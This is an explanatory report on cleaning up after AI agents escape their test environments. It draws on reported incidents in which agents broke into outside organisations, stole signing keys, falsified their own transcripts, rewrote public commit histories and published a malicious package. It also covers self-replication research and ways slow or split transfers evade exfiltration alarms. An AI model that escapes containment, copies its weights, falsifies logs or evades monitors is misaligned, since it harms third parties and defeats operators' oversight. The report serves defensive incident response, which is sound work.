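The operator can calculate the lowest average speed needed to copy the model out, using the model's size and the dates between which a transfer could have happened, and compare it with the traffic in its network logs. In July, OpenAI's agents had working routes to the internet for about eleven days, so a 1 TB model would have had to leave at an average of at least about 8 Mbit/s, less than many home broadband connections provide. Counting from May 26, when agents first got out through the package server, lowers that minimum to under 2 Mbit/s. If the logs show that total unexplained traffic averaged less than the minimum, no complete copy of that size left by the routes they cover.

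Compression weakens the check because it makes a copy of the model smaller. Ordinary file compression saves fairly little on weights, but storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one byte cuts a 1 TB model to 0.5 TB, usually with some loss of quality. A smaller model derived from the original takes up even less space. The operator should therefore base its threshold on the smallest version worth stealing, which is a matter of judgement.

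Splitting a transfer across many connections defeats alarms that check each connection separately. A hundred transfers of 10 gigabytes to a hundred addresses add up to a terabyte, and none of them need look unusual. Operators can detect this by totalling all the data that leaves each machine, regardless of destination. Totals may not reveal a slow transfer, which also defeats alarms that check each hour separately. At 10 Mbit/s, a copy leaves at about 108 gigabytes a day. On a network that legitimately sends out 50 TB a day, that is 0.2 per cent of the traffic, well within the usual variation.

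Operators can address this by measuring traffic at points where the normal volume is small. An inference server normally needs to send out little besides text. If it produces 10,000 word fragments a second at about four bytes each, it sends 40 kilobytes a second, and sending 1 TB at that rate would take about 290 days. An operator can cap the server's output a little above this rate, so that even weights disguised as replies would leave very slowly. The cap has to apply to the whole fleet, though, because a hundred such servers together could send 1 TB in about three days.

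Measurements of traffic leaving the network miss some copies. A cloud provider can copy files from one customer's storage to another's without sending them through the customer's network, so the operator needs the provider's storage logs too. The load balancers that OpenAI's agents set up, which direct traffic from the internet to internal machines, are another path that the usual measurements might not cover. Blocking all outgoing traffic by default, as Anthropic now does on its computing clusters, reduces the number of such paths and makes the remaining traffic easier to add up.

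### Listing new accounts, keys and scheduled jobs

To find footholds, the operator compares its accounts, keys, installed programs and scheduled jobs with a copy of the configuration from before the incident. Anything new that doesn't match an approved change is suspect. The comparison has to be broad. OpenAI's agents created user accounts, scripts, pods, software repositories and load balancers, so a search for accounts alone would have missed most of what they created.

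The search also has to go back far enough. OpenAI dates the start of the Hugging Face incident to July 8, but agents had been creating accounts and files before then. A list of everything created since July 8 would have missed those accounts and files, and a configuration backup from early July might already have contained them.

Access tokens forged with a stolen signing key never appear on lists of issued tokens, because the server has no record of issuing them. Operators can look for them by comparing the tokens that have been used with those the server issued. Any used token that the server did not issue is a forgery. A forged token leaves no trace until it is used, so this comparison misses any that are still unused.

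OpenAI's records from July may be patchy on this point. The changes it lists since the incident include a consistent baseline of monitoring across its research environments, covering identity and access, networks and the systems that control the clusters. It is also adding sensors on individual machines. Both changes suggest that coverage had varied between environments.

### Reviewing past transcripts

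A transcript records a single run, with the task, the model's reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. It is the best place to learn what an agent was trying to do, and it can reveal things the agent left behind that no scan would connect with the incident, such as a password posted on a public website. But the operator first has to choose which transcripts to read, and in the two best-documented cases that choice caused more trouble than the reading.

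On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

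In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and asked whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. In August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found the break-in while putting together transcripts for METR to examine, in a set from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic says it had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agents had missed that set.

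Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under two per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the July review, mainly because it didn't depend on someone's judgment of which tests were risky. Its weakness is the first stage, because a scan for signs of internet access could easily miss an agent that left messages or keys on an internal server. Such messages and keys were much of what OpenAI had to clean up.

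On their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. These turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the location of the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

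They could measure this because the message board was a second record of the same events. They drew 100 messages from it at random and had AI agents search for the run that had written each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages, the likely author but not the action for six, and nothing for one. The test covers only activity on the board, but the agents under investigation also exchanged files through outside services. An agent that worked alone and never visited the board could be missing from both records.

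The extra transcripts added detail and also changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been and did not yet know that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### How far the records can be trusted

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, whose recorded commands or results did not match what had happened on the machine. Wijk and colleagues found only falsifications that were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but they point out that more sophisticated falsification would be designed to be harder to detect. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of an interest in deceiving people rather than the test's scorer.

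OpenAI states in its report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Neither report resolves this apparent conflict. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, but then there is a cleaner record than the one the investigators received.

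A falsified transcript is a problem for a clean-up even if the agent did not mean to hide from its operator, because responders may use the transcript to work out which files the agent copied or which keys it opened. After July, they would want to confirm anything important from a storage or network log that the agent could not access.

Parts of the record were also missing. Wijk and colleagues estimate that restarts of the agents' containers erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board, and some transcripts stop early for unknown reasons. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In their tests the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An error that large could prevent investigators from matching an action with the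 network traffic it caused.

The model's reasoning can mislead too. It looks more dependable than the recorded actions, since Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents doctored it to fool the scorer. But in one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public internet while repeatedly reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed this case because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they took the models' stated beliefs largely at face value. By September, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on those beliefs.

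### Reading with AI

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too much for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit in six days. The agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour and rated what they found from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote reports for the humans.

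Those reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the three investigators could check only part of them. They describe the agents as often unreliable and expect that errors remain. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified entries, which the investigators found only in follow-up work. They then designed a sweep specifically for tampering, which led them to the 96 transcripts. In a clean-up, too, a sweep may work well only after somebody knows what to look for.

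GPT-5.6 Sol was used to analyse the transcripts, but about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one. An operator could reduce this risk by using an unrelated model as a second reader and having people check random transcripts, including some that neither model flagged.

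A final human review does not guarantee a better answer. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments earlier this year, human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Wijk and colleagues still believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of their agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible without the agents.

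### How long discovery takes

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it ended, which is quick compared with the other known cases. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on July 24, although the earliest dated from April, and disclosed them on July 30. The January break-in took about seven months to find and was disclosed on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had accessed Medicare, the American public health-insurance programme, on June 18. Google confirmed a May incident in September but may have known about it earlier.

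The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic began its own search because another company had disclosed an incident, and the fourth case came to light because outside investigators needed data. Anthropic acknowledges that until then it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Only one run in 23,500 was affected, so a sample is likely to miss the affected runs.

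Both companies have since moved towards monitoring runs in real time. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested its own monitor on an incident it had already studied.

Slow discovery also limits the other checks, because logs expire. Transcripts may be kept for years as research data, but records of network traffic and file access are often deleted much sooner. If an operator keeps traffic logs for 90 days and discovers in August that an agent got out in January, it can still read what the agent wrote but no longer has the logs to measure how much data left its network.

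## Searching for copies and hidden deployments outside the operator's systems

Outside its own network, an operator can't list files, read logs or measure traffic. It has to work out where a copy could be and then ask whoever controls those machines to look. Knowing what a copy needs narrows the search. To run, a model needs hardware with enough memory to hold it. Somebody has to pay for that hardware, unless an agent has taken over someone else's account or machine. The copy also needs a network connection to reach the hardware and to do much once it is there.

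Those needs make a large model hard to hide. A 1 TB model occupies 16 data-centre chips, which cost $768 a day at an assumed price of $2 an hour each. An agent spending its own money would leave payment records, and one using a stolen account would leave the bill to the owner, who would probably query it. A small model can run on a home computer at almost no cost, but it is much less capable. The risk from outside copies therefore depends largely on how quickly small models are catching up.

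### What current systems can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, breaks self-replication into skills and measures them with a set of tasks called RepliBench. In one task the model tries to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it tries to buy computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 per cent, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60 per cent. Models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new hardware and keeping their access to it.

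AISI thought the models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages (getting the weights, getting hardware, installing the copy and keeping it running), it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that in December 2024 a team at Fudan University told two openly available models to copy themselves, and that one succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that hacked another computer, installed a model's weights and a harness on it, and started the copy, which could then do the same to the next machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded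 in 6 per cent of attempts and the newer Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download and run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* points out that the researchers chose the target machines and left them weakly defended. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can set up another model on a poorly protected machine. To leave a copy of itself there, it would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, a step the experiment did not include.

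A model's size is another obstacle to copying it unnoticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very noticeable. He knew of no case of anyone doing this outside a test. His argument is strong for monitored networks but weaker for devices such as home televisions, whose traffic few people monitor.

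In October, two Anthropic researchers took up that possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which looked at cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, which takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, got a model running on eight of the nine hardware types they tried. The researchers estimate that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they could match the replication skills of today's much larger ones by the end of 2026. The copies might double only every few days, but there would be no central point at which to shut them off.

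Nobody has yet shown a small model spreading across a network by itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, a 744-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight machines on a simplified test network in four out of five trials, and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model. The smaller open models in the test could not spread without GLM-5.2's help.

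Cheap devices are also very slow. Fifteen TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that writes 50,000 tokens during a task needs about a day and a half. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work, according to *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told reporters that the likelihood is unknown but not zero. Her assessment seems about right, though an operator planning for next year should give more weight to the trend than to the speed of today's TV boxes.

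The evidence looks quite different depending on whether it comes from real incidents, from tests or from reasoning alone.

| Behaviour | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using other people's cloud accounts | Real incident: OpenAI's agents in July |
| Getting code to run on strangers' computers | Real incident: Claude Mythos 5, during a test with an accidental internet connection |
| Installing a model on a hacked computer, then repeating this from there | Tests on weakly defended machines that the researchers had chosen |
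| A small model spreading unaided across cheap devices | Separate parts of the process, in tests |
| A leading closed model copying out its own weights and running elsewhere | No publicly known case |
| A copy split up and stored on private devices until it is safe to return | Conjecture |

### Agents that carry on with a different model

Opus 4.6 installing Qwen on a hacked machine suggests that any search for weights could miss a surviving agent. The agent's instructions and memory might persist after an incident and run on somebody else's model. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* makes this argument about OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a handful of text files define an agent. Such an agent would need to copy only those files, though it would rely more on outside resources.

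Revoking the agent's credentials would not stop a harness that had switched to another company's service. The operator would have to persuade that company to close the account. If the harness used an openly available model on its own hardware, there would be no such company to ask.

Open models are probably the weaker choice for long tasks for now, so the few companies that sell access to the best models could still do a lot to stop an agent of this kind. The operator can help them recognize it by sharing distinctive passages from the agent's instructions and notes, which the companies could search for in the queries they receive. A match would be good evidence that the agent had used a company's model, but finding no match would mean less, because an agent can reword its notes and some companies keep queries only briefly.

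### Tracing what the agents touched

Most of the outside search starts from the places an agent is known to have visited, rather than from a hunt for self-copying models. The operator can list these places from transcripts, outgoing traffic and the credentials the agent obtained, and then notifies whoever runs each of them. The notice should give the recipient specific details to search for: the times, the network addresses and accounts the agent used, the hashes of any files it left, and the names of any credentials it saw.

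Even a small act by an AI can require a lot of tracing. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download Python code. The package was online for about an hour, but it ran on 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

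Removing the package from PyPI stops new downloads there but does not remove it from those 15 systems. Each owner has to find out what the code did, which passwords it could have read, and whether a backup now contains it. Organisations often keep their own caches of public packages, so one of their machines could install the package long after PyPI had deleted it. The count of 15 would also leave out anyone who had downloaded the package without running it. To find them, the operator would have to ask PyPI for its download records and try to identify the people behind them, some of whom may appear only as a shared company address.

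Publishing the package also required an account and an email address to register it. Both are footholds too, because anyone who can still log in to them could publish again. IST reports that Mythos 5 tried and failed to get money for a phone number, but completed the registration anyway. Free services may therefore matter more to a search than payment records, at least for agents that need an identity rather than expensive chips.

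In July, AISI had to trace its agents' activity after its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but some of what the agents had made was on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and only GitHub could remove it. GitHub later disabled the agents' fake accounts, according to Eastern Eye's *When Anthropic and OpenAI crossed the line*.

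One agent had also edited its earlier comments and rewritten the recorded history of its code changes, so anyone who checked the public pages afterwards would have seen its revised version of events. In such a case the operator should ask the site for its internal logs, which an ordinary user can't edit. Published accounts differ on how much there was to trace. Eastern Eye counts 19 incidents, while IST counts 17 unsanctioned actions.

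Third parties vary widely in how well they can answer an operator's questions. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over four and a half days. But Hugging Face uses AI to defend itself, and IST warns that similar intrusions at less well-defended organisations could easily have done more damage. A small firm that keeps a week of logs may honestly reply that it found nothing. The operator should ask what the firm searched and how far back its records go before counting that reply as a clean result.

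### What cloud providers can check

An agent might also have rented or taken over machines that the operator doesn't know about. Cloud providers hold the best records of this activity. They know who opened an account and how that person pays, which chips the account uses and for how many hours, where its logins come from, and how much data it has received.

If the size of a missing copy is known, a cloud provider could look for accounts that received a transfer of about that size, rented enough chips to hold the weights soon afterwards, and then kept the chips busy. Many honest customers also fit that description, because downloading and running a large open model looks the same. The search is much easier if the operator can supply the hour of a suspicious transfer and the address it went to, because the provider then only has to look up one account instead of screening every customer.

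Identity checks on new customers can stop an agent from opening an account under a false name, although AISI tests whether agents can pass such checks. They don't stop an agent from taking over an account that a real customer opened. In July, OpenAI's agents got into a customer's environment at Modal Labs, and any identity check would have correctly identified that customer.

Even when usage looks suspicious, a provider may not be able to tell which model is running. Its contracts may forbid it to inspect customers' data, and encryption may prevent it from doing so. It can question the account's owner or suspend the account. Suspension works whatever the machine contains, but if the provider also deletes the disks, the operator loses the evidence of what was there. Providers also cannot report on servers that people run at home.

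Searches take longer when the machines are in different countries. In one run that The Decoder describes, a Qwen agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each. An operator tracing those copies might need help from companies, and perhaps courts, in all four countries, while the agent could keep moving as easily as before.

### Testing which model a service runs

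When an operator can reach a suspicious service but can't see the machine behind it, fingerprinting tries to identify the model from its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes one such method, designed to check whether companies renting out open models were serving the versions they advertised. An operator searching for a stray copy could use the same method.

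1. The operator chooses a set of prompts that leave room for many different answers, such as the first half of a sentence.
2. It sends each prompt several times to its own copy of the model and several times to the unknown service. It needs more than one answer because a model picks its words partly at random.
3. A program scores the similarity of each pair of answers, for example by the share of positions at which both have the same character.
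4. The program averages the similarity among the operator's own answers (*A*), among the service's answers (*B*), and between the two groups (*C*). It then calculates *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
5. To see how large that result could be by chance, the program mixes all the answers together, deals them out into two random groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps a thousand times.

If both groups come from the same model, an answer should resemble the other group about as much as its own, so the result will be close to zero. When *A*, *B* and *C* are all 0.40, the result is exactly zero. If *A* and *B* stay at 0.40 but *C* is only 0.25, the result is 0.30. The operator concludes that the models differ when the real result is larger than, say, 95 per cent of the random ones.

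With that threshold set at 95 per cent, the test will wrongly declare an exact copy to be a different model about one time in twenty. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin's original use, this error would be a false accusation against an honest company, but in a search for a stray copy it means the operator misses the copy. The operator would therefore want a stricter cut-off for declaring a difference, or a second test.

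Altered copies are the larger problem. Gao, Liang and Guestrin designed a test to catch companies that had quietly changed a model. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical change 77 per cent of the time. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's models in the summer of 2024, they found that 11 were serving something different from the weights Meta had released. This sensitivity is a drawback when searching for a stolen copy. If a thief or an agent has compressed the model or fine-tuned it (trained it a little further), the test will often correctly report that the two models differ, and the operator may rule out the service.

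A looser test is to check which of many known models the service resembles most. This can recognise a lightly changed copy, but it makes mistakes of its own. Models trained on the original's outputs may resemble it without sharing any weights, and heavy fine-tuning can make a real copy look like a different model. If an operator tests 10,000 services and wrongly flags 1 per cent, it has 100 false matches to investigate, and it usually can't inspect the services' weights to settle the matter.

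Developers can make copies of a model easier to identify by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase. An unrelated model would be very unlikely to give the same answer, so a match would be strong evidence that a suspect model is a copy. The developer has to do this training before the weights leave its systems, and further training may erase the response.

All fingerprinting methods also require a service that answers queries from outsiders, so the operator cannot test a copy that serves a single agent behind a password.

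### Copies that people share

Public repositories are easier to check because the operator can download a suspicious model and compare it with the original, as it would a file in its own storage. The operator can also monitor code-sharing sites for pieces of the harness, passages from the agents' notes, or leaked credentials. These searches find only what someone has posted publicly, but people who obtain an interesting model often share it.

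Once a model's weights have leaked outside the operator's systems, getting them back is close to impossible. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, which removed pages. But BitTorrent has no central server to send a request to, and the people who already had the files kept them. Developers soon built new models on top of the leaked ones.

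The takedowns may have made LLaMA less convenient to find, and they gave well-behaved companies a reason to avoid it. An operator with a dangerous model could still find it worthwhile to slow the spread this way, but it could not honestly say afterwards that no copies remained.

LLaMA spread because people wanted it. If an agent left a copy on a forgotten server, nobody would be sharing it yet, and if the operator found it first, it might be the only one. Searching quickly therefore matters a great deal before anyone else notices the copy, but makes little difference once it has been on a public forum for a week.

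### Pieces hidden on private devices

The hardest case described so far is a hypothetical one from Gruetzemacher, in which a hostile AI system splits its weights into pieces and stores them on many people's devices before its operators contain it. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the model when people seem to be relaxing their precautions. Gruetzemacher concedes that the computation and delays might be excessive. The system would also need many stolen passwords, and he thinks getting them would take long-term planning and strong hacking or persuasion skills.

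A rough calculation shows that a copy split across many devices would also be hard to keep intact. Cutting 1 TB into 1 GB pieces gives 1,000 pieces, and losing any one of them would damage the copy. If one device in ten is wiped, sold or broken within a year, a single set of pieces has practically no chance of surviving intact. Storing five copies of each piece raises the chance to about 99 per cent, assuming that the devices fail independently, but then the owners of 5,000 devices must all fail to notice.

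The operator has no practical way to search everyone's phones and televisions. The program that follows the news is a better target because it has to stay active and hold the passwords for the pieces. Device makers and internet providers could also look for many machines holding or sending pieces of the same unusual file, if the operator knew what the pieces looked like.

If such a system had spread very widely, governments might consider much cruder measures. In a 2025 RAND study that Gruetzemacher discusses, Michael Vermeer examined three: specialised AI tools, a shutdown of the global internet, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (a nuclear explosion far above the ground that damages electronics over a wide area).

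Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tools. A "hunter/killer" would track down the rogue system and destroy it, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so releasing it might leave people with two systems to control. "Digital vermin" would multiply quickly and compete for computing resources, either depriving the rogue system of them or exposing it. Vermeer is unsure that they could compete. They would also do little against a dormant copy, which would lose only some storage space if the vermin needed it.

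Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the global internet particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown would still disrupt a rogue system, though he expects the system would probably keep spreading. Both kinds of shutdown stop messages but leave stored files intact. An electromagnetic pulse might destroy some of those files, but Gruetzemacher places it among measures that could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people and should be used only when the alternative is worse. Nobody could be confident that the pulse had reached every drive, since shielded or disconnected equipment might survive.

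*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. Many thought that if rogue AI agents were responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. This spread was built into the scenario, so the exercises are not evidence of how likely it is. They do suggest that governments would struggle to identify the attacker before choosing a response. Participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether the attack came from China, terrorists or an AI system, and they had no quick way to find out.

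One nearly certain remedy for hidden copies, according to Gruetzemacher, is to replace all the network and computing equipment instead of searching it. He doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

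## Making surviving copies and access useless

An operator that can't find every surviving copy or means of access can change the things they depend on. Replacing all the world's computers is the extreme form of this approach, which works well on a smaller scale. A stolen password stops working when the operator changes it, even if nobody knows who has it. An encrypted copy of a model is useless once the key no longer exists.

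### Revoking credentials and signing keys

Many servers check a password only at login, then issue a token that states who the holder is, what they may do and when the token expires. The server signs the token with a secret key. When the holder returns with the token, the server checks the signature and expiry date but may not check the password again. Existing tokens can therefore keep working after a password change until they expire. The server can keep a list of cancelled tokens, but it can list only tokens it has a record of.

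Someone who steals the signing key can forge tokens for any user, with any expiry date. To stop this, the operator has to replace the key and make every server reject signatures from the old one. That also cancels all legitimate tokens, so staff must log in again and automated jobs fail until someone updates them.

When a key is stolen from a server, it is safer to build a clean server first and create the new key there. On July 13, OpenAI's agents stole the package server's signing key while running their own code inside the server. If OpenAI had replaced the key while the agents still had that access, the agents could have read the new one too.

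Some keys also protect other keys. On July 19, agents reused material that included what they needed to decrypt the signing key. According to OpenAI's timeline, the secrets they read that afternoon included the package server's master key and join key. In software of this kind, a master key typically encrypts the server's other secrets, and a join key lets another service connect as a trusted partner. If an operator replaced the signing key but kept the old master key, an intruder might be able to decrypt the replacement. Operators should therefore replace the keys that protect other keys first.

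Revoked credentials can still serve as alarms. If the server records every attempt to use one, an attempt after revocation suggests that someone or something still holds it.

Only the organisation that issued a credential can revoke it. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. OpenAI could delete the message, but only Hugging Face and its users could disable the credentials.

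### Rebuilding machines

The operator rebuilds a machine by wiping it and reinstalling everything from an image, a master copy of the software. This removes even undiscovered leftovers from its disks, as long as the image and any restored data are clean.

Events at OpenAI on July 19 show how responders can come to doubt the image itself. Agents stole tokens for the platform that automatically builds and tests software for the research environment. Responders would need to rule out tampering before trusting images from that platform, though the theft alone doesn't mean that the agents altered any software. The agents also obtained a clone of a worker machine's disk and attached it to a pod of their own. Reinstalling the original machine would not have affected the clone. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clone was among the storage volumes that disappeared half an hour later.

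Sometimes the operator can't inspect a machine well enough to trust it even after it has been repaired. In May 2023 Barracuda Networks, an American security company, discovered that attackers were exploiting a flaw in its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that scans a customer's incoming mail. Barracuda sent out patches within days, but in early June it told customers with compromised appliances to replace them immediately, whatever patches they had installed. The attacks had begun the previous October, and patching a flaw doesn't remove malware that attackers have already installed through it. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the attackers had responded to the clean-up by changing their malware and adding new ways to stay on the appliances. In August the FBI repeated the advice to replace them and called the patches ineffective.

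Even replacing an appliance could fail to remove malware. Mandiant later described malware that hid in an appliance's saved configuration, so loading the old settings onto a new appliance could infect it.

Barracuda could recommend replacement because only about 5 per cent of its active appliances showed signs of compromise, and it supplied new ones free. Replacing a cluster of AI chips would cost far more. An operator would probably replace one only if it suspected tampering with the firmware, the low-level software inside the components, because an ordinary reinstallation leaves firmware in place.

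### Closing the path of entry

A machine rebuilt from a flawed image has the same flaws, so the operator needs to close the route the agents used before reconnecting the machine. OpenAI blocked the known routes through its package server on July 6, and agents found another within two days.

On July 20 it began making broader changes. It deleted the private network links between the research environment and a service that fetched web pages, and added controls against creating internet-facing load balancers. It later removed the package server. Unlike a patch, removal also eliminates undiscovered flaws, but researchers then have to work without the server.

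Closing an escape path does not affect a copy that has already left. It may not stop an agent with a stolen key either, since the agent could use the key to gain access the way an authorized user would.

### Rekeying the weights

If an agent has copied an encrypted weight file to a forgotten disk, that file becomes useless only when the operator destroys every copy of its key, including any in backups. Encrypting the operator's own copy under a new key doesn't change the stray file, which the old key still opens. OpenAI has said it began rekeying the affected checkpoints, but not what it did with the old keys.

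Large systems often encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt that key with a wrapping key. Replacing the wrapping key takes moments, because only the small data key has to be re-encrypted. However, anyone who already has the data key can still read the weights. To shut that person out of future copies, the operator must re-encrypt the weights with a new data key, which takes about 17 minutes for one terabyte at one gigabyte a second. The person could still open any old copy they had kept, because the operator can't destroy a key that someone else holds.

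An inference server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so destroying the key doesn't stop an instance that is already running or affect a copy that someone took from the server's memory.

| Residue | Revoking credentials and signing keys | Rebuilding machines | Closing the path of entry | Destroying old encryption keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of weights | Blocks logins to fetch them; leaves existing copies alone | Removes those on rebuilt machines | May stop a copy from leaving | Disables encrypted copies anywhere |
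| Running instances | Cuts off services that require a login | Ends those on rebuilt machines | Blocks one way out | No effect until they need to reload the weights |
| Harness with credentials | Cuts it off from the model wherever it runs | Removes it from rebuilt machines | May cut off its connection | No effect if it uses a model that is already running |
| Footholds | Disables accounts and keys; leaves programs installed | Removes programs; leaves stolen keys working | Blocks return through the same flaw | Usually no effect |
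| Notes and cached files | Disables any credentials in them | Removes them, unless a backup restores them | No effect on existing files | Disables encrypted files only |
| Material with third parties | Disables the operator's own credentials | No effect | No effect | Disables encrypted weights only |

None of these measures affects a decrypted copy of the weights on somebody else's hardware, because that copy can run without the operator's credentials, network or keys.

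### Deleting data

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them. The current American guidance on doing better is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, revised for the first time since 2014. The draft that Chandramouli and Hibbard published in July 2025, two months before the final version, defines three levels of deletion:

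- To clear a drive, the operator overwrites every location that ordinary commands can reach. This protects against simple attempts at recovery.
- To purge a drive, the operator makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, usually with the drive's built-in erase commands, and may be able to use the drive again.
- To destroy a drive, the operator makes both recovery and further use impossible, for example by melting or burning it.

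Clearing can miss a lot of data on modern drives because they keep spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but offers the user only 900. The other 124 could still hold old data, and that is enough space for a medium-sized model. Repeated overwriting, once common, with as many as 39 passes, doesn't solve this, and the draft advises against it.

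Cryptographic erasure purges encrypted data by destroying its key. It can take a fraction of a second on a drive of any size, and it may be the only way to purge cloud storage, where the customer can't reach the physical drives. The draft requires that the data was encrypted before it first reached the drive and that every copy of the key is destroyed. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on the method if someone has backed up the key or deposited it elsewhere, unless the organisation is very sure where those copies are.

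That warning matters for AI developers, who often keep keys in a separate key-management service that has its own backups. NIST says the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable and gives guidance on destroying them.

The draft guidance assumes that an organisation knows where its data is, and says that one which hasn't identified the locations will probably lose control of some of its drives. It recommends a certificate for each drive, recording the serial number, the method, the tool and who checked the result. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that without good tracking, these certificates prove only that someone wiped those particular drives. If a forgotten checkpoint were on an unlisted drive, nobody would notice that the drive had no certificate.

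The draft also requires little checking of the result. After clearing or purging, staff check whether the tool finished without errors, and they needn't sample the drive's contents unless their organisation requires it. This is sensible for an old office computer, but if an agent has had full control of a machine, a success message from that machine is weak evidence that the data is gone.

### Remote attestation and integrity checks

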